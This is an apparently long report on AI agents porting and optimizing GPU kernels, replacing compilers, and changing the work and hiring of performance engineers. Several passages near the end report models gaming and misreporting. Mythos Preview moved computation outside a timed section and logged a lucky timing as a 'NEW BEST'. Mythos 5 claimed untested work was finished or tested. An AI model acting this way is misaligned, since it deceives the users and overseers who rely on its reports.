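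Agents did more of the routine work of getting code to run at all. They repair translated code until it compiles, and where a CUDA library has no AMD equivalent, they can write a shim, a small piece of code that imitates the missing functions. Zhang and colleagues say researchers can therefore use AMD's chips without mastering the details of the hardware. This saves the researchers effort and takes some work away from the specialists they would otherwise have asked for help.

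Agents were not the only way to reduce tuning. A recommendation model can contain thousands of different matrix shapes, too many to tune one by one, so the engineers wrote a formula called Origami that predicts the best tile size. Leaving out some refinements, it works like this:

total time = ⌈tiles ÷ processors⌉ × time per tile

time per tile = first load + steps × max(arithmetic time, memory time) + final store

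The brackets mean rounding up, which accounts for the extra round that leftover tiles need, as in NVIDIA's A100 example. Arithmetic and loading overlap, so only the slower of the two counts at each step. With 20 tiles, 8 processors and 1 millisecond per tile, the work takes three rounds, or 3 milliseconds. If the tiles were a quarter larger, each would take about 1.25 milliseconds, but there would be only 16, so the work would take two rounds, or about 2.5 milliseconds.

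Origami compares all its options in microseconds. On average, its choices reached 93% of the performance of exhaustive tuning, without running any tests on the chip. Moving it to another accelerator mostly requires changing a few numbers, such as cache sizes and memory speed. The formula that took over the tuning involves no machine learning, and only people who understood the chip could have written it.

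Some of the largest gains came from changing the models. The MI350X has 1.6 times as much memory as the B200, so the engineers processed more examples at once on each GPU and stored results instead of recalculating them. Together with other changes to the models and how their work was divided, this made training 20% faster and improved the models' predictions. An agent told to speed up a kernel would not find such a gain, because it lies outside the kernel. The paper has 58 authors, which makes it seem unlikely that one person and an agent could have done all of this in a weekend, although 58 isn't a count of the engineers on the port.

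### Patches, tests and approval

AMD's *GEAK V3* describes a system of agents that works on a whole code repository. GEAK finds the files that a kernel depends on, and finds or writes tests for correctness and speed. It does not change the tests once the search starts, so every candidate is judged by the same tests. Several agents then try different ideas in separate copies of the code, and the best change that passes becomes the starting point for the next round. At the end, an engineer receives a patch (a list of the lines to change), the timings and a report.

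AMD has used GEAK on real workloads. A better attention kernel improved one of its entries in MLPerf, an industry speed contest, by 8% to 10%. Another kernel more than doubled the throughput of the DeepSeek V4 model on the MI355X and cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 3.7.

One of AMD's examples shows how specialised the changes can be. A kernel used a logarithm, which takes several instructions, to find the largest power of two that fits into a number. GEAK's version reads the answer directly from the number's bits. In the standard 32-bit format, eight of the bits store the exponent plus 127. The number 10 lies between 2³ and 2⁴, so those bits hold 130, and subtracting 127 gives 3. This and two other changes nearly doubled the kernel's speed. Experts have long known the trick, but an engineer has to remember it and notice where it applies.

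Another example shows why someone should read the patch. The kernel sorts points from a laser scanner into cells, each of which can hold a limited number. The original used one thread, which took the points in order and stopped adding to a cell once it was full. GEAK divided the points among many threads and, with other changes, made the kernel 14 times as fast. In the code AMD published, however, the points that end up in a full cell depend on which threads get there first. Each cell's counter also keeps rising after the cell is full, whereas the original stopped at the limit. Code elsewhere may cap the counter, and AMD counts only patches that pass its correctness tests. But a test in which no cell fills up would miss both differences, and an engineer who knows how other code uses the counter would want to check.

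AMD offers GEAK for research, without assurances of safety, and tells users to run their own evaluations. The engineer who accepts a patch is therefore responsible for it.

AMD (2026) also introduced Hyperloom, which is meant to automate the tuning of whole serving workloads. It finds the slow parts of a model and passes them to GEAK. In the podcast *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents* (Bronsdon, 2026), AMD's Anush Elangovan says the company optimized 14,000 models this way in one pass. A company is unlikely to assign engineers to tune 14,000 models by hand, so most of this work probably would not have been done otherwise.

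Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI models, released Together Compiler in November 2026. The compiler runs agents in parallel and can test hundreds of candidate kernels in one run. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports that an overnight run replaces weeks of expert work for each model and chip. Together's own benchmarks show up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on the MI355X. Company policy still requires an engineer to approve every change before it reaches customers, however well it did in testing, because an error in a kernel can take down a service.

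Together has not explained how engineers carry out these reviews. Careful reviews would limit the system's speed. If the kernels are as long as Amazon's, engineers will probably check the test results instead of reading the code. Their approval would then mainly establish who is responsible, and errors that the tests miss would still pass review.

The data company Databricks has put more emphasis on automating the checks. Its *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) presents a system of agents that generates and validates specialised kernels. These kernels are easier to speed up because each handles a narrow range of cases, but a company then needs many more of them and more checking. Automatic validation makes such a large collection practical.

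### Why the success rates differ so much

Other leading AI companies still report a lot of human involvement, which seems odd if Claude can write nearly all the kernels for a port. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". A month earlier, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code.

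| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kernel code in one port that Claude ported or wrote | Nearly 100% |
| OpenAI | Training-run monitoring tasks that agents completed | 79% |
| OpenAI | Model-serving code tasks that agents completed | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | About 88% |

These figures are compatible, partly because Anthropic counted who wrote the code, while Google DeepMind counted whether a person was involved at all. If an engineer sets a goal, corrects the agent once and approves the result, the change belongs in Google DeepMind's 88% even if the agent wrote every line. Even Brown's weekend port might qualify, since an engineer connected the machine and set the goal.

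OpenAI's 25% success rate is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's port, because prompt processing is also part of serving a model. One difference is that OpenAI reported a rate over many tasks, whereas Anthropic reported a single success, which a company could show investors even if its agents failed three times out of four.

The other difference is how easily a program can check the work. Most of what is needed to check a port already exists, because the model runs correctly on another chip and that version defines the right answers. An agent can therefore keep trying all weekend without asking anyone. Much other serving code has no such reference. For instance, a change to how a server shares its time among users may help some of them and slow others down, or fail only under heavy traffic. Someone has to decide what counts as an improvement before an agent can test for one. OpenAI's result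 for monitoring training runs fits this explanation, since an agent can compare a run's measurements with what engineers expect.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a test is worth. Suppose an agent succeeds on one attempt in four. If its attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

When an agent makes ten attempts at a task, a reliable test lets it pick out the good one by itself, and without that test a person has to look through all ten. Extra attempts help less than they would if they were independent, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. Even so, the difference in testing could mean that the same model looks nearly autonomous on kernels but needs constant help with the software around them.

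The length of the task matters too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A port that would take months by hand is far longer, but it suits agents because it breaks down into many kernels that they can test separately. Meta's decision to process more examples at once on each GPU can't be divided this way because it affects memory, speed and model quality together.

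### What happened to the engineers

None of these companies has said that it cut, moved or hired engineers because agents now write its kernels. The closest thing to a report of replaced labour is about OpenAI. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents have taken over some troubleshooting from internal support teams, and staff now use human-run support channels less. It is not known whether the support teams shrank or turned to other problems.

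The "dozens of engineers" in the Anthropic comparison are hypothetical. The company was deciding whether to buy AMD's chips and might never have assigned so many people to a trial. If so, the agent made a cheap trial possible and displaced nobody at Anthropic. If anyone lost work, it was the AMD engineers whose help Anthropic declined, and they had plenty of other work. The trial also contributed to an order for AMD's next generation of chips, which will need new kernels.

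There was little sign of relief for AMD's engineers. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues thanked several of them for working "997" (nine to nine, seven days a week) to improve the software and deal with bug reports. Elangovan says AMD has expanded its automatic testing roughly tenfold, but Shan and colleagues found that its engineers' main complaint was a shortage of reliable GPUs for development and testing. An engineer working on large serving systems used to need a couple of servers, but may now run dozens of agents that each need GPUs to test their code. AMD expected to add 8,000 GPUs for this work during the year, but Shan and colleagues thought that would still not be enough.

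## Doing without the compiler or the kernel library

The agents that port models to AMD's chips use existing languages and compilers. Some engineers now argue that agents could skip those tools. That would threaten another group of specialists, those who build compilers and kernel libraries.

A kernel library or a specialised kernel language handles details that people would otherwise have to work out, and it guarantees behaviour. An engineer who writes a matrix multiplication in Triton describes what happens to each block of data, and Triton's compiler determines which thread handles which numbers, when to fetch data and where threads must wait for one another. Every kernel built on a library uses the same tested operations, so engineers can rely on those operations without rereading the code.

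### Deleting a layer of C++

*Retire the Abstractions* (Sul and Ré, August 2026) argues that agents can handle the detail instead. Sul and Ré's Stanford group makes ThunderKittens, a C++ library for writing GPU kernels. In 2025 they wrote a megakernel, one large kernel that does the work of many. It was too complicated to keep in their heads, so they first built a layer of C++ to hide some of the detail. Even then, they spent a couple of months on race conditions (errors that depend on which thread arrives first) and deadlocks (threads that wait for one another forever).

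In 2026 they built another megakernel, for a different kind of model, but removed the layer and had agents write the code directly for the chip. The prompt contained the ideas that would have gone into C++ templates, in what Sul and Ré call "an incomplete, messy form". They expect specialised GPU languages, including ThunderKittens, to become unnecessary in 2027 or sooner.

The agents still depended on Sul and Ré, who, for ordinary kernels, tell the agent which instructions to use and how to divide the work among groups of threads. No agent can yet produce a megakernel from a single request. Sul and Ré don't say how long the second megakernel took, so their account is better evidence that experts can work without the layer than of how much time this saves.

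Sul and Ré acknowledge that teams lose a guarantee when they give up a shared library. Teams that use ThunderKittens all test the same operations, so one team's fix helps the rest. If ten teams each write their own megakernels, they have ten separate sets of bugs. When Sul and Ré deleted their layer, they kept the reference implementations, the limits on numerical error and their own sense of what a good timing profile looks like. They admit that they already knew the field and that a newcomer might still need the library to learn from, and for now they continue to maintain it.

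### A language model in place of Triton's compiler

*AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes et al., 2026) measured what happens when GPT-6 Astra replaces Triton's compiler. The compiler normally takes a kernel through several intermediate forms to PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, and NVIDIA's assembler then turns the PTX into machine code. In the study, GPT-6 Astra wrote the PTX but the assembler still produced the machine code, so the model replaced only the part of the process that does most of the optimizing.

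They fixed the sizes of the data, the number of threads and the model of GPU. For a Triton kernel K and a PTX program P, correctness then means

P(x) ≈ K(x) for every permitted input x

where ≈ allows a small rounding error. The goal is the fastest P that meets this condition and uses memory safely. The search works much like GEAK's, with several subagents trying out changes separately and the best version that passes starting the next round. The tests use random inputs chosen to provoke numerical errors.

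Costa and colleagues tested twelve common kernels on three generations of NVIDIA chips and, on the B200, ten kernels from recent research. The baseline was Triton's own code, autotuned on the same GPU.

| Kernel | Speed relative to autotuned Triton |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar simple operations | Within about 1% |
| Softmax | 1.08 to 1.29 times |
| Convolution | 1.17 to 2.23 times |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication, H100 | 0.83 times |
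| 8-bit matrix multiplication, H100 | 1.61 times |
| FlashAttention, B200 | 1.37 times |
| BitDelta, B200 | 3.34 times |

The largest gain was on BitDelta, which stores a fine-tuned model as changes to the weights of its base model. It reduces each change to a single bit b, which stands for 2b − 1, so either +1 or −1. Triton's code unpacks each bit, calculates 2b − 1 as an integer, converts the result to a 16-bit floating-point number and stores it in on-chip memory. In 16-bit floating point, +1 and −1 differ only in the sign bit, so the generated code moves the stored bits into the sign positions, producing two finished values per instruction, and sends them straight to the matrix units.

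A simple kernel usually cost less than $1.50 in model fees, and a convolution or matrix multiplication about $5 to $12. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds for almost nothing, so the expense makes sense only for kernels that run constantly. Results also varied between runs, with five attempts at the same 8-bit convolution producing kernels that ran at 1.71 to 2.23 times the speed of Triton's.

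The model correctly translated every kernel in a randomly generated set, each about 150 lines long and implementing no known algorithm, which suggests it was not reproducing kernels from its training data. This ability is recent. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, code from GPT-5.4 reached 73% of Triton's speed and code from GPT-5.6 Sol reached 97%. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to match Triton.

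### Tested kernels and proved kernels

Costa and colleagues give no overall correctness rate, because the search discards any version that fails. The remaining versions have passed only random tests, so the team also used Volta, a verifier that analyzes a kernel using symbols instead of numbers and proves that it matches the original.

Volta did not cover many of the newest GPU instructions. When the team accepted only kernels that Volta could prove correct, the best 16-bit matrix multiplication on the B200 fell from 1.03 times Triton's speed to 0.24, and FlashAttention fell from 1.37 to 0.78. The team therefore extended Volta from 42,000 lines of code to 60,000. It could then check ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten from recent research.

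Those six leave out the three research kernels with the largest speedups, including both versions of BitDelta. Volta treats floating-point numbers as exact, so it can't analyze code that edits their individual bits, which is probably why BitDelta is missing. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their additions to Volta are sound, and an error in them could let a faulty kernel pass. Removing the compiler's optimizer saved the engineering work it required but created a need for work on verification.

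### The case for keeping compilers

*LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them* (Klaiber, 2026) compares compiling to video encoding. A language model asked to convert a video runs an existing program such as ffmpeg, because generating the encoded file token by token would take an absurd amount of computation. Similarly, a compiler can plan the use of on-chip memory in milliseconds, while a language model would need billions of operations for each of thousands of tokens. The argument is persuasive for ordinary software, which programmers recompile all the time, but weaker for a kernel that runs on thousands of GPUs for months, because that much use repays a $12 search.

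Compilers are also repeatable. *I still care about the code*, an essay on Martin Fowler's website, argues that language models don't give the "repeatable, predictable output" of a compiler, and the five different convolutions support this. A company can still store the winning PTX and run exactly the same code every time, but it must generate and check the kernel again whenever someone changes the source.

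Compilers are not correct on all inputs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 new bugs, found over three years of testing C compilers with random programs. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program. But fixing a bug in a compiler fixes it for every program compiled afterwards, whereas a mistake in one generated kernel may have to be found again in the next.

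The number of kernels makes this worse. The blogger maderix imagines a company with five model designs, four kinds of chip, three number formats and four ranges of batch size, which makes 240 combinations. At $12 each, generating a kernel for every combination would cost less than $3,000, but the company would then have 240 programs to test, and to maintain whenever a driver changes. Maderix says that a team that builds the machinery to manage all this has built a compiler, but a worse one.

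There is experimental evidence that agents themselves work better with a compiler. In *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the same kernel either directly in CUDA and PTX or in a new language that required it to declare each buffer and each point where threads wait for one another. These declarations let a compiler find many errors before the code ran and show the agent where they were. With the new language, the median result was 1.14 times the speed of a tuned kernel, compared with 0.93 times for direct code, and the agent took about half as long. Each method had only three runs, and the best direct run beat the weakest run in the new language.

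The advantage may shrink as models improve. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, NVIDIA's researchers gave three models a small language with a grammar of about 170 lines. Kernels from the weakest model, GPT-5-mini, went from 0.40 to 1.27 times PyTorch's speed, and the stronger models gained less. The developers of TVM expect part of the compiler to remain anyway. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, quotes their proposal for a shared "minimal, stable ML compiler foundation" on which agents could choose their own optimizations.

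### A C compiler written by agents

If compilers are still necessary, agents might be able to write them. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an attempt at Anthropic in early 2026, in which Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and took another. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

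Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback that the agents received. Compiling Linux nearly stopped the project because it was one enormous task, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then used GCC, a long-established C compiler, for most of Linux's files and Claude's compiler for a random remainder. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down. This let them fix different bugs at the same time, but the method required a correct compiler to exist already.

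The new compiler produced slower programs than GCC did with all optimizations turned off. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, ran eight standard benchmark programs and found that performance was on average more than 70% lower than with GCC. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that at least one optimization was present in the code but did nothing, which tests that check only a program's answers would not reveal.

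Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the compiler's source code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls the compiler real progress and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He found a textbook design with nothing novel, and several choices that seemed intended to pass the tests and would not generalise. He concludes that machines will take over rewrites and migrations while engineers concentrate on design. Lattner was running a compiler company, Modular, so he had a stake in that conclusion, but anyone can check his criticisms against the published code.

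Regehr (2026) checked how badly the compiler had been fitted to its tests, using two leading compiler-testing tools made by his research group. Earlier trials had found wrong output for 14 of 101 random programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr reduced each failing program he found to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to repair the compiler. One bug was a division optimization that treated large unsigned numbers as if they fitted into a signed format that holds only half their range. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 further programs from each tool produced no wrong output.

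This answers part of Lattner's worry about generalisation, since a compiler built only to pass its original tests would have needed far more than 11 repairs. The repairs did not make the compiler competitive. Regehr says that for people who work on production compilers it "isn't even a useful prototype", because it barely optimizes and its bugs were ones a serious compiler would not contain.

### Agents as compiler engineers

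Improving an established compiler is a better test of a compiler engineer's job than writing a new one. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) tested whether agents could implement small optimizations that contributors had already added to LLVM, without seeing the human solutions. No agent matched the experts on both validity (whether the change is correct) and profitability (whether it is worth making).

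Agents may be able to supply the missing guarantee themselves. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) presents Axon, a compiler for which Claude Code wrote the code and the proofs, in a language that lets a computer check every step of the proofs. Each of Axon's optimizations must produce a certificate that matches the steps of the new program to steps of the old one. A checker, itself proved correct, tests the certificate against 31 conditions and discards the optimization if the certificate fails. A faulty optimization can therefore make a program slower but never wrong, and nobody has to read the proved code.

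The proofs depend on a description of what each processor instruction does, and people have to trust or test that description. In the follow-up, *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), Rinard ran random instructions on both the description and a real machine and looked for differences. He also ran random tests of the compiler, and at first most of them exposed a defect or a rejected certificate. Agents repaired every one of these problems and updated any proofs the repairs affected.

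### Which jobs would go and which would grow

If agents make kernel languages unnecessary, the engineers who design those languages and write their compilers lose work first. They would no longer have to update translation steps for every new chip. Demand would shift to reference implementations, difficult tests and formal descriptions of new instructions, such as the 18,000 lines added to Volta. These engineers are well qualified to write them, but one verifier can serve every team that writes kernels, so this work may need fewer people than the languages did.

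If agents keep using compilers, more of the design jobs survive and the routine ones shrink. On CAKE, people approve changes and describe what the compiler should check for, while agents write and maintain the checks. Klaiber expects language models to write much of the code that adapts compilers to new chips. Engineers would gain some work designing languages and error messages for agents.

The evidence supports the first outcome for heavily used kernels on well-documented NVIDIA chips, where a $12 search can already beat Triton. It supports the second for compilers that millions of programs share. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, calls production compilers "artifacts of a software community", and a C compiler written for $20,000 lacks the decades of bug reports and repairs behind GCC.

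Neither outcome has yet led to a documented job loss. GCC is free, so nobody was going to pay a team to write another C compiler. Biggar, in *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, estimates that his compiler for the language Darklang would have taken him two years of full-time work. Instead, he supervised Claude Code in his spare time over a holiday. Buyers also still value compiler expertise highly. According to maderix, Qualcomm announced in June 2026 that it would buy Modular for $3.9 billion.

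## What performance engineers are tested and hired for

Hiring tests are more direct evidence of which engineering skills are scarce than Qualcomm's offer for Modular, which priced only the company as a whole. A test helps an employer only while few people do well on it. Anthropic has used one for performance engineers since early 2024 and has had to redesign it twice because its own models became able to pass it.

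In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume writes that by late 2023 Anthropic was buying accelerators faster than it could find people to tune code for them. Hume, a lead on the performance team, spent two weeks writing a four-hour take-home test. Candidates could use AI tools, as they would at work. Over 1,000 people have completed the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. One early candidate scored far above the rest and, soon after joining, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little on their résumés to recommend them.

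### A simulated chip and a tree of numbers

Candidates speed up a program for a chip that exists only as a simulator. As on a TPU, the programmer decides what to keep in fast memory and which operations run at the same time. Each clock cycle, the chip can do 12 operations on single numbers, 6 operations on groups of eight numbers, 2 loads from main memory, 2 stores and 1 selection or jump.

*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), an engineer's account of the public version, describes the task. The program has 256 input values and a tree of 2,047 random numbers in 11 levels, where each number branches to two below it. Every value starts at the top and repeats three steps 16 times:

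1. Combine the value with the number at its current place in the tree.
2. Scramble the result with a fixed formula.
3. Move down to the left if the result is even and to the right if it is odd, or return to the top from the last level.

The score is the number of clock cycles the program takes. According to Mintlify's *Welcome to the Performance Challenge*, the starting program, which does one thing at a time, needs 147,734. Each round of the three steps takes about 16 arithmetic operations and one load, and the chip can do 12 + 6 × 8 = 60 arithmetic operations per cycle. This gives two limits:

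arithmetic: 256 × 16 × 16 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,092 cycles

memory: 256 × 16 ÷ 2 = 2,048 cycles

A program that runs everything in parallel therefore still spends half its time waiting for memory. It can avoid many of the loads because the top of the tree is small. All 256 values start at the same number, so the program can load it once. The top four levels hold only 15 numbers. The program can keep these in fast memory and select the right one for each value. The values pass through these levels twice, which takes eight of the 16 rounds, so this removes half the loads and lowers the limit set by memory to 1,024 cycles.

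After that, the difficulty is keeping every part of the chip busy in every cycle. The engineer wrote a small compiler to pack the operations together and cut the cycle count from 2,107 to 1,218. The largest single gain, from 1,498 to 1,240, came from moving some of the group operations to the single-number units, which had been idle.

The test leaves out much of what makes real chips hard to program. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, by another engineer who studied the test, notes that every instruction takes one cycle and that there are no caches, and calls the test "an OK proxy" for a compiler engineer's work.

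### How Claude overtook the applicants

By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried Claude Opus 4 before its release, and it beat almost everyone who had taken the four-hour test. He had the model work on the problem until it began to struggle, then used that point as the start of a second version of the test. Candidates now began with a program that took 18,532 cycles, according to Mintlify. Hume also cut the time to two hours, mainly because four-hour sessions were hard to schedule.

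The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and then stopped, concluding that memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people reach the same conclusion. After Hume told the model how few cycles were possible, it found the trick needed to go further. Its score after two hours matched the human record for that time, which was set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

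| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about equal to the best person in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours in Anthropic's testing system | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in that system | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved system | 1,363 |

Claude Opus 4 never got below the 2,048-cycle memory limit, which suggests that it did not find the trick. All of Claude Opus 4.5's results are below that limit.

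The two-hour limit favours Claude, because people typically spend half of that time reading the problem. With unlimited time, the best human solution was still well ahead of Claude's in January 2026, although Anthropic did not disclose the number. Doing well on a clearly defined optimization problem within a few hours was no longer a scarce skill, though in early 2024 it had been rare enough to hire for.

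### After the test became public

In January 2026 Anthropic released the original test and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code. It warned that the threshold might change as new models came out. By March the threshold was already a weak filter. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours and 1,347 some hours later. Claude Opus 4.6 then took over and reached 1,280. The person running the experiment wrote about five short sentences, including "keep going".

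Weaker results had become cheap. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 cycles in 30 minutes for $3, about the same result as Claude Opus 4 achieved after many hours. Another two hours brought almost no improvement.

The best people stayed ahead for a while. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* reports a score of 1,158 cycles, reached with some help from language models in simplifying the arithmetic. That score ranked only 32nd on a community leaderboard. In February, *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* stated that a solution under 1,000 cycles was possible. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the page for the current leaderboard, lists a later run in which Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in four hours from a single request. This is below the 1,092-cycle limit, so the model must have reduced the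 arithmetic as well as packing it tightly.

The 999-cycle result comes from one run, and Paradigm says other attempts may turn out differently. Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 1,378 cycles in three hours. People had also been publishing detailed solutions since February, and Fable 5 may have learned from them in training. The best human score was never disclosed, so it is unclear whether 999 cycles beats it. The result, which took an afternoon, is at least close to what a specialist thought possible.

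A second employer, George Hotz's company tiny corp, used the same challenge to look for people who could write code worth keeping. Baidya recounts that the company reached 1,340 cycles with a fairly general version of its own compiler, tinygrad. Hotz offered an interview to anyone who could beat that with "a beautiful PR", meaning a code change good enough to add to tinygrad. A model that produces a fast program for one fictional chip would not meet that standard.

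### Puzzles unlike the job

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and wanted candidates to show what they could add with AI, as they would at work. Other colleagues suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But Claude works so quickly that a candidate trying to steer it would always be behind, and the best strategy might be to watch it work.

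Hume's first attempt at a replacement came from one of the hardest kernel optimizations Hume had done at Anthropic. The task was to transpose data (swap its rows and columns) in a TPU's registers without bank conflicts, which occur when several accesses need the same section of memory at once. Claude Opus 4.5 instead transposed the whole computation and left the data as it was, which had not occurred to Hume. When Hume changed the problem to rule this out, Claude still solved it once it had more time to think. Engineers have struggled with transposition on many kinds of chip, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

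The next attempt used puzzles unlike anything in ordinary work. Hume based them on Zachtronics programming games such as Shenzhen I/O, in which each chip holds only about ten instructions. Candidates try to write the shortest program that solves each puzzle, using a tiny, awkward instruction set. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on the first puzzle Hume tried, and colleagues who had not worked on the test could still outperform the model. Candidates get no debugging tools, but they can add print statements or have a model build a debugger in a few minutes, and the test partly measures that choice.

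Early scores on the new test correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, but the test no longer shows candidates what the job is like. Hume regrets this, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The loss is hard to avoid, because many engineers have already met any realistic kernel problem, which is why a model can solve it. The puzzles favour people who reason well without examples, and someone who has spent ten years tuning kernels may have little advantage over a bright graduate. Hiring this way is sensible if most of the work left for people is work nobody has done before. Hume had only early results to support that assumption, and expected that newer models might solve the puzzles too.

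### A training program made 52 times faster

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and tells it to make the program as fast as possible while passing the same correctness tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

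Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup in real training, because the size of the gain depends on how slow the original program is. The human figure records how long people take to reach a fourfold speedup, not how far they could get in a month. The comparison shows that Claude does this kind of work much better than it did a year earlier, and much better than a person can in one working day.

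Anthropic also found in June that it had run the test on machines with different processors, which affected the timings, so it repeated the test on identical machines. Claude Opus 4 then averaged 3.95 times, Mythos Preview 60.81 and the newer Mythos 5 69.61, so the rapid improvement was real. (The same document lists the earlier result for Mythos Preview as 42, not 52.) Claude Opus 4.8 averaged only 32.64, less than its predecessor, because it usually stopped after one round of further work, judging the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to its predecessor's.

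Performance engineers were still useful here, because the models' reported timings were sometimes misleading. Anthropic found that in some attempts Mythos Preview had moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timer measured only a lookup of the finished answer. The company excluded invalid attempts, and people checked the highest scores. In another case, after the same model finished optimizing code for a user, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky timing. Its notes gave a typical time of 7.58 microseconds but recorded 7.473 as a "NEW BEST". Anyone who accepted that record would have credited the model with a 1.4% gain that did not exist, and companies with large fleets make decisions based on smaller differences.

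Anthropic did not run the speed test on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many such tests. In an assessment quoted by Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR found that the model was especially strong where success is easy to measure and feedback is plentiful, but still below expert level where the work required judgement, such as deciding what to measure. Both the hiring test and the speed test have easily measured results and plentiful feedback.

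### What engineers at Anthropic do now

Hume wrote in January that performance engineers at Anthropic "still have lots of work to do" and that the company needed more of them. Their work had shifted towards difficult debugging, system design and performance analysis. They also worked out how to verify that systems were correct, and made Claude's code simpler and more elegant. Hume found these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. That probably also makes the work hard to automate for now, because a model can't improve by trial and error at a task that nobody can score.

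There is good evidence that the checking is necessary. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 by its staff. In 41, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. While monitoring a software release, for example, it reported no sign of errors because it was searching for only one type, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated under a different name. Similar mistakes affect work on accelerators. When a user had Mythos Preview write a tutorial on adapting GPU optimizations to another chip, the central argument concerned a method that Anthropic's production models did not use. A triple-check that the user requested then found four more errors, including a function that did not exist.

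Other parts of Hume's list may not last. By June, many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code had become about as good as people's, which leaves less for engineers to simplify. Claude had also begun to do some hard debugging. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and in about two hours it found the one obscure setting that caused the crashes. Anthropic estimates that finding it would normally take two to three days.

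Verification seems the most secure of these tasks, partly because agents create more need for it. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now also reads every change. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

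Anthropic has said that none of its recent models is close to replacing its research engineers, especially senior ones. The people making this judgement use the models daily, so it deserves some weight. But Anthropic has a stake in the answer, because a model that could replace all its research engineers would cross a risk threshold in its own safety policy. The statement is also only about full replacement, and a company could need fewer engineers long before that.

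### What employers advertise for

Other employers differ in whether they want the same mix of skills, judging by three job adverts from 2026: OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Kernel Performance & AI Tooling*, NVIDIA's *Senior Inference Engineer, GPU Kernel Optimization* and AMD's *Sr. Staff GPU Software Performance Engineer*.

| Employer | Kernel skill | AI agents | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Depth in kernels, chip design, compilers or a related field | Build and improve AI tools that optimize kernels; debug generated code | $266,000–445,000 |
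| NVIDIA | Working knowledge; must be able to read low-level GPU instructions | Experience building or directing agents required | $184,000–287,500 |
| AMD | Write, profile and tune kernels; expert knowledge of GPUs preferred | Not mentioned | $204,000–306,000 |

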